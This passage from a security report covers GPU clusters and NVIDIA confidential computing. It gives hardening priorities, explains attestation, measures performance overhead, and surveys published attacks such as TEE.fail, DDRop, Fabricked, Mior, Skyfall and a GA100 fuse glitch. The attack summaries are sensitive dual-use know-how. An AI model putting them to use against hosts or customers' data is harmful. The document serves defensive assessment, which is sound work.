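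Detailed logs from thousands of processors can slow a cluster and fill its storage. In the draft, Guo and colleagues rank logs from the management zone highest, then the access zone, with storage and computing lower. This is reasonable for a cluster with trusted users, but a malicious tenant on a GPU cloud starts in the computing zone. A provider should at least record which customer used which GPU there, every container with special rights and every action taken as root. It should store these records on another machine, where an intruder with root on the GPU server can't erase them.

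### Priorities for a company with its own servers

1. Take BMCs, monitoring tools and job-submission services off the public internet, and require logins inside the network too. This closes the routes that criminals have used most often and costs little.
2. Remove credentials that GPU servers don't need, and narrow the rest, so that one break-in doesn't expose the whole company.
3. Allow container images only from approved sources, update the Container Toolkit promptly and install drivers in stages.
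4. Turn on the IOMMU, and also ECC on cards where many people can run their own code.
5. Pay for separate cards only where teams must not see each other's data. Hardware partitions are a good compromise for most small models.

### Priorities for a cloud customer

1. Limit who can reach your services, and give each program narrow, short-lived keys. The provider usually can't correct these mistakes for you.
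2. Find out which updates are your responsibility. If you rent a virtual machine with a whole GPU, they normally include the driver.
3. Ask what you share with other customers, and what the provider clears and checks between rentals. For sensitive data, choose a whole card or server over a cheaper share.
4. Keep logs and backups in a separate account that the GPU server can't change.

### Priorities for a GPU cloud provider

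1. Put each customer in a separate virtual machine, because a container alone is too weak a boundary.
2. Keep customers' programs away from the management network, and require logins on every internal service they might reach.
3. Keep enough spare servers to drain and update the others within days, and tell customers in advance how much notice they will get.
4. Clear GPU memory and check firmware between customers, and isolate the links between their GPUs.
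5. Turn on ECC and the IOMMU by default, and record errors by customer as well as by card.

A provider can still sell cheap time-sliced GPUs if all the programs on a card belong to the same customer.

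## Encrypted GPU computing and attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect data and models even from someone who already controls the host, whereas updates and monitoring make the host harder to take over. For example, a hospital could run a model on patient records using a rented cloud GPU, and the provider's staff or an intruder with root access to the host would see only encrypted data.

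NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key the hypervisor never has. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The hospital's program and NVIDIA's driver both run inside the virtual machine, and the host passes a whole GPU through to it. The hospital then has to trust the CPU, the GPU and its own software, but not the hypervisor, the host's kernel or the BMC.

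### One session, from start-up to clearing

Much of what outsiders know about the GPU's side of a session comes from experiments that Gu and colleagues ran on an H100.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip's fuses (tiny switches that can't be reset once set). When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, and each processor on the GPU starts only after a similar check.

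The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, so that different kinds of traffic have separate keys. The GPU also blocks the host from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register locations from the host, and only 1,042 returned anything other than zero or an error. NVIDIA doesn't document what those 1,042 locations do, so outsiders can't tell whether it is safe to leave them open.

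The hospital still needs proof that it is dealing with a genuine GPU. The GPU produces an attestation report containing 64 records, with fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs it with a key derived from the secret in its fuses. The CPU produces a separate report on the virtual machine. The hospital's software traces the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA, checks whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of them, and compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's reference values. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

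The driver normally accepts no work until the checking software or the user marks the GPU as ready. However, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), a GPU in developer mode is already marked as ready even though it fails attestation. A customer who skips attestation could therefore send data to a GPU that isn't fully protected.

Once both reports pass, the hospital sends its records to the virtual machine. The H100 can't read the machine's encrypted memory, so the driver encrypts the records with a session key and puts them in a staging area in ordinary host memory. The GPU copies them by DMA, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. A counter changes with every message, which stops the host from recording a message and sending it again later. The results go back the same way.

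At the end of the session, the GPU resets, deletes its keys and wipes the protected memory before the host can reach it again.

### What each generation encrypts

The GPU has to decrypt data to calculate with it, and on the H100 the data stays in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the program runs. The protection there comes from blocking the host's access and from the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip's package. Later products encrypt more of the connections:

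| Product | Between CPU and GPU | Between GPUs | The GPU's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Plaintext, with access blocked |
| Blackwell B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably plaintext, with access blocked |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted | Not supported in 2025 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Protected, but NVIDIA doesn't specify how |

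The B200 entry is uncertain because sources disagree about whether its memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that data also stays encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed and did not test the security. NVIDIA's release notes mention encrypted memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package. The B200's memory is inside the package, like the H100's, so it is safer to assume that it holds plaintext.

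The Vera Rubin NVL72, the newest of these products, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack, including its connections, as one protected area. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every link between its chips. That would let a customer run a model too large for one server without exposing the traffic between chips.

Blackwell GPUs can also work without the staging area. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU can join the protected area and use the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link. The CPU and any switch between it and the GPU must support this.

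### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with confidential mode on and off, using one server with eight B200s and Intel TDX CPUs. With good settings, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% for language models and by 10% to 13% for training on all eight GPUs. With some ways of running a model, throughput fell by 30% to 40%.

The calculations ran at almost full speed. The delay comes from sending commands and data over encrypted connections, so it depends on how often and how much a program sends.

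With encryption, sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test that imitated a model generating text, each step needed about 181 commands and took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the commands in advance so that the GPU could run them as a single batch, the step took 2.59 milliseconds with encryption and 2.50 without, a difference of less than 4%.

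Large transfers reach only about 10 GB per second, because roughly one CPU core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. At that rate, an 80 GB model takes about eight seconds to load. The delay hardly matters if the server runs the model for weeks, but it would matter if the server switched models every minute.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds overhead to every byte, which batching doesn't reduce. One large model ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight, where the chips had more data to exchange. Training involves far more of this traffic, and a ten-day run on eight GPUs would take 1 to 1.5 days longer.

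Asad and Grunseid call the losses of 30% to 40% avoidable. This is true when the software's settings cause them, but work with long inputs and short outputs also causes them. A company that uses a model to sort long documents into categories can't avoid those losses by changing a setting.

Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures. NVIDIA also found minimal overhead for inference in its own Blackwell tests, but it has the same interest. Neither result is much evidence of the overhead of training across many servers. Asad and Grunseid used only one server, and NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list direct copying between servers' memory as incompatible with confidential mode.

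### Leaks in the messages between CPU and GPU

Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver encrypted the contents of its messages to the GPU's management processor but left most of the information about the message queue in plaintext. An attacker who controlled the host couldn't read the encrypted commands but could see when the driver made each call. By changing the queue's pointers, the attacker might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder calls.

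The time a transfer took also gave a rough idea of its size. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

This attack needs no physical access. The leaked information reveals much less than a prompt or a model's weights would, though an attacker might combine it with other clues about what the customer is running. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information too and hiding the timing differences. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has made these changes.

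### TEE.fail and other attacks on the memory slots

The TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, requires control of the host's kernel and brief access to the inside of the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) used less than $1,000 of second-hand parts to build a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a news report that the attack takes three minutes.

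The recorded traffic is encrypted, but when a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the CPU produces the same encrypted result both times. The researchers exploited this to build a dictionary of encrypted values whose meaning they knew, then used it to work out a secret key that Intel's CPUs use to prove that their attestation reports are genuine.

An attacker with this key can sign a report for any computer, even one with no protection. Chuang and colleagues also took an NVIDIA report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. Applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in confidential virtual machines, accepted the reports while the applications' work ran unprotected.

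The attack used a genuine GPU report from the wrong machine, without breaking the GPU's encryption or forging NVIDIA's signature. The customer normally guards against this by using the CPU's report to verify the software that queries the GPU, so a forged CPU report makes the GPU's report much less useful. The customer would then send private data to a machine that the attacker can read.

Neither AMD nor Intel plans a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that SEV-SNP isn't designed to stop physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with an update.

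Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept attestation reports only from CPUs known to be in a secure building. This is sensible, but it requires trusting whoever runs the building, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The risk is small at a large cloud provider with guards and locked rooms, but much greater on a marketplace where strangers rent out their own servers.

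A newer, cheaper attack can also change data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a board that costs less than $200 and makes a memory module ignore some of the CPU's writes. The CPU then accepts old data as current, because it checks that the data is encrypted but not that it is the latest version. On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers used this to read a protected virtual machine's memory and replace the fingerprint that proves which software the machine started with.

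### Software attacks on AMD's virtual machines

Researchers at ETH Zurich broke AMD's protection several times in 2026 without physical access to the server. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacks it during start-up. A security processor in AMD's chips fills in a table that records the owner of each page of memory, and the hardware uses this table to keep the hypervisor out of protected virtual machines. A malicious BIOS can divert some of the processor's writes so that they never reach the table. The hypervisor can then switch on a debugging mode to read and change the victim's memory, or forge its attestation report. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time.

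XCA's *Staleus* (2026), published on the website for this group of attacks, describes an attack that requires control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS. The attack changes a setting so that the security processor uses outdated copies of data.

The next attack, Mior, redirects the security processor's writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The researchers think the processor checks its writes by reading the values back, and the card can return the expected values. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior let the team read and write a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They tested only one AMD Zen 5 CPU, so it is less certain that Mior works on older models.

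Skyfall, by researchers from ETH Zurich and Google, makes a protected virtual machine fail to start and then reads data left in the CPU's cache. The team recovered a disk-encryption key, but first changed the victim's kernel to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to run the machine one step at a time.

| Attack | Protection attacked | Physical access needed? | Fix |
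|---|---|---|---|
| Message leaks (2025) | NVIDIA H100 | No | Unclear |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | None planned |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | Updates for most server CPUs in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | Available |
| Staleus (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | AMD has issued an advisory |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Both companies exclude physical attacks of this kind |
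| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | AMD firmware dated 12 August, with platform firmware due to reach server makers in December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | CPU update dated 12 August, with platform firmware due to reach server makers in November |

Researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, found the StackWarp flaw. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) explains that the flaw let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine.

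These attacks target the CPU, but they also affect GPU security because the virtual machine holds the data before the driver encrypts it and fully controls the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

AMD releases fixes for the software attacks, but they have to be installed by the provider, which the customer is trying not to trust. Customers should therefore set their attestation checks to reject servers with older firmware.

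Schlüter and colleagues considered both AMD's and Intel's designs, but found Intel's checks too poorly documented to analyse. The series of attacks on AMD therefore doesn't show that Intel's design is safer against a hostile BIOS. AMD publishes more of its start-up code, which helped the team find the flaw and helps other researchers check the fixes.

### The voltage attack on the GA100

Confidential computing also relies on nobody being able to change a chip's fuses after it leaves the factory. In November 2026, a researcher known as Kate showed that the fuses can be changed on the GA100, the chip in NVIDIA's A100. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* explains that she briefly disturbed the chip's power supply while it was starting, which let her burn fuses that NVIDIA had designed to stay locked.

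Kate used the method on the CMP 170HX, a cheap cryptocurrency-mining card. NVIDIA had disabled much of the card's GA100 chip, but she raised its usable memory from 8 GB to as much as 80 GB and switched on more groups of cores than a normal A100 has. The attack requires physical changes to the card and takes between one and 48 hours. She told NVIDIA before publishing, and the company hasn't commented publicly. NVIDIA can do little about cards already sold, because the flaw is in the chip itself.

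Kate's work is good evidence that someone with physical access to a GA100 can override limits that NVIDIA meant to be permanent. She unlocked parts of the chip but didn't extract a secret key or forge an attestation report. Her work also doesn't break NVIDIA's confidential mode, which the A100 doesn't have. The H100 has a newer design, and her results don't show whether the same method would work on it.

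She also didn't test error correction (ECC) or hardware partitions, and the fast links between GPUs don't fully work yet. A company that buys used A100s should test all of these, because a converted mining card might report the right amount of memory but lack the error correction or isolation the buyer expects.

### Earlier attacks that confidential computing would stop

Confidential computing is most useful against an intruder who has already taken over the host. An intruder who used a container escape or a stolen BMC password should find other customers' virtual machines encrypted and be unable to access the GPU's protected memory. Confidential computing would probably also have stopped Eclypsium's researchers from changing a model through the DPU, because other devices can't directly access the protected memory. Wiping the GPU between sessions prevents leaks of leftover data.

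The customer still has to protect files on disk. An intruder can copy an unencrypted model from the host's storage without reading the virtual machine's memory. The customer can encrypt the model beforehand and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation.

Flaws in the customer's own software remain just as dangerous. If a Ray server inside a confidential virtual machine accepts jobs from anyone, as in the ShadowRay campaigns, an attacker's job runs inside the protected area with access to the data there. A malicious model file or an unpatched AI gateway could give an attacker the same access. Attestation would still pass because the virtual machine started with the expected software. The intruder might also be harder to notice, since a monitor on the DPU can't read the encrypted memory. The company would need to run its monitoring inside the virtual machine.

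Confidential computing doesn't stop whoever controls the host from disrupting a service by shutting down the virtual machine, cutting off its GPU or deleting its files. Gu and colleagues list such attacks as outside what the technology is meant to prevent.

Encrypted GPU computing would stop some timing leaks but not all. A customer with a whole GPU does not share the chip with other customers, and Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA turns off detailed profiling and some precise timers in confidential mode. The host can still observe when data moves and how much, which might reveal the length of a question or an answer.

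Rowhammer is the main attack not yet tested against confidential mode, because the GPUs on which researchers have flipped bits all come from the Ampere generation, which lacks that mode. On an H100, where data stays in plaintext, confidential mode wouldn't prevent a flip, so the card would depend on its ECC. Even a successful attack like GPUBreach should give root only inside the attacker's own virtual machine. That limit would protect other customers, but not a company that runs untrusted programs next to its own data.

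Memory encryption, as on the RTX PRO 6000, could make bit flips harder to exploit. With some methods, one flipped bit scrambles a whole block when the GPU decrypts it, so an attacker couldn't precisely change a page table but could still crash a program or ruin a model. With others, one flipped bit changes only one bit of the decrypted data, so encryption would offer little protection unless the GPU also checked the data for changes.
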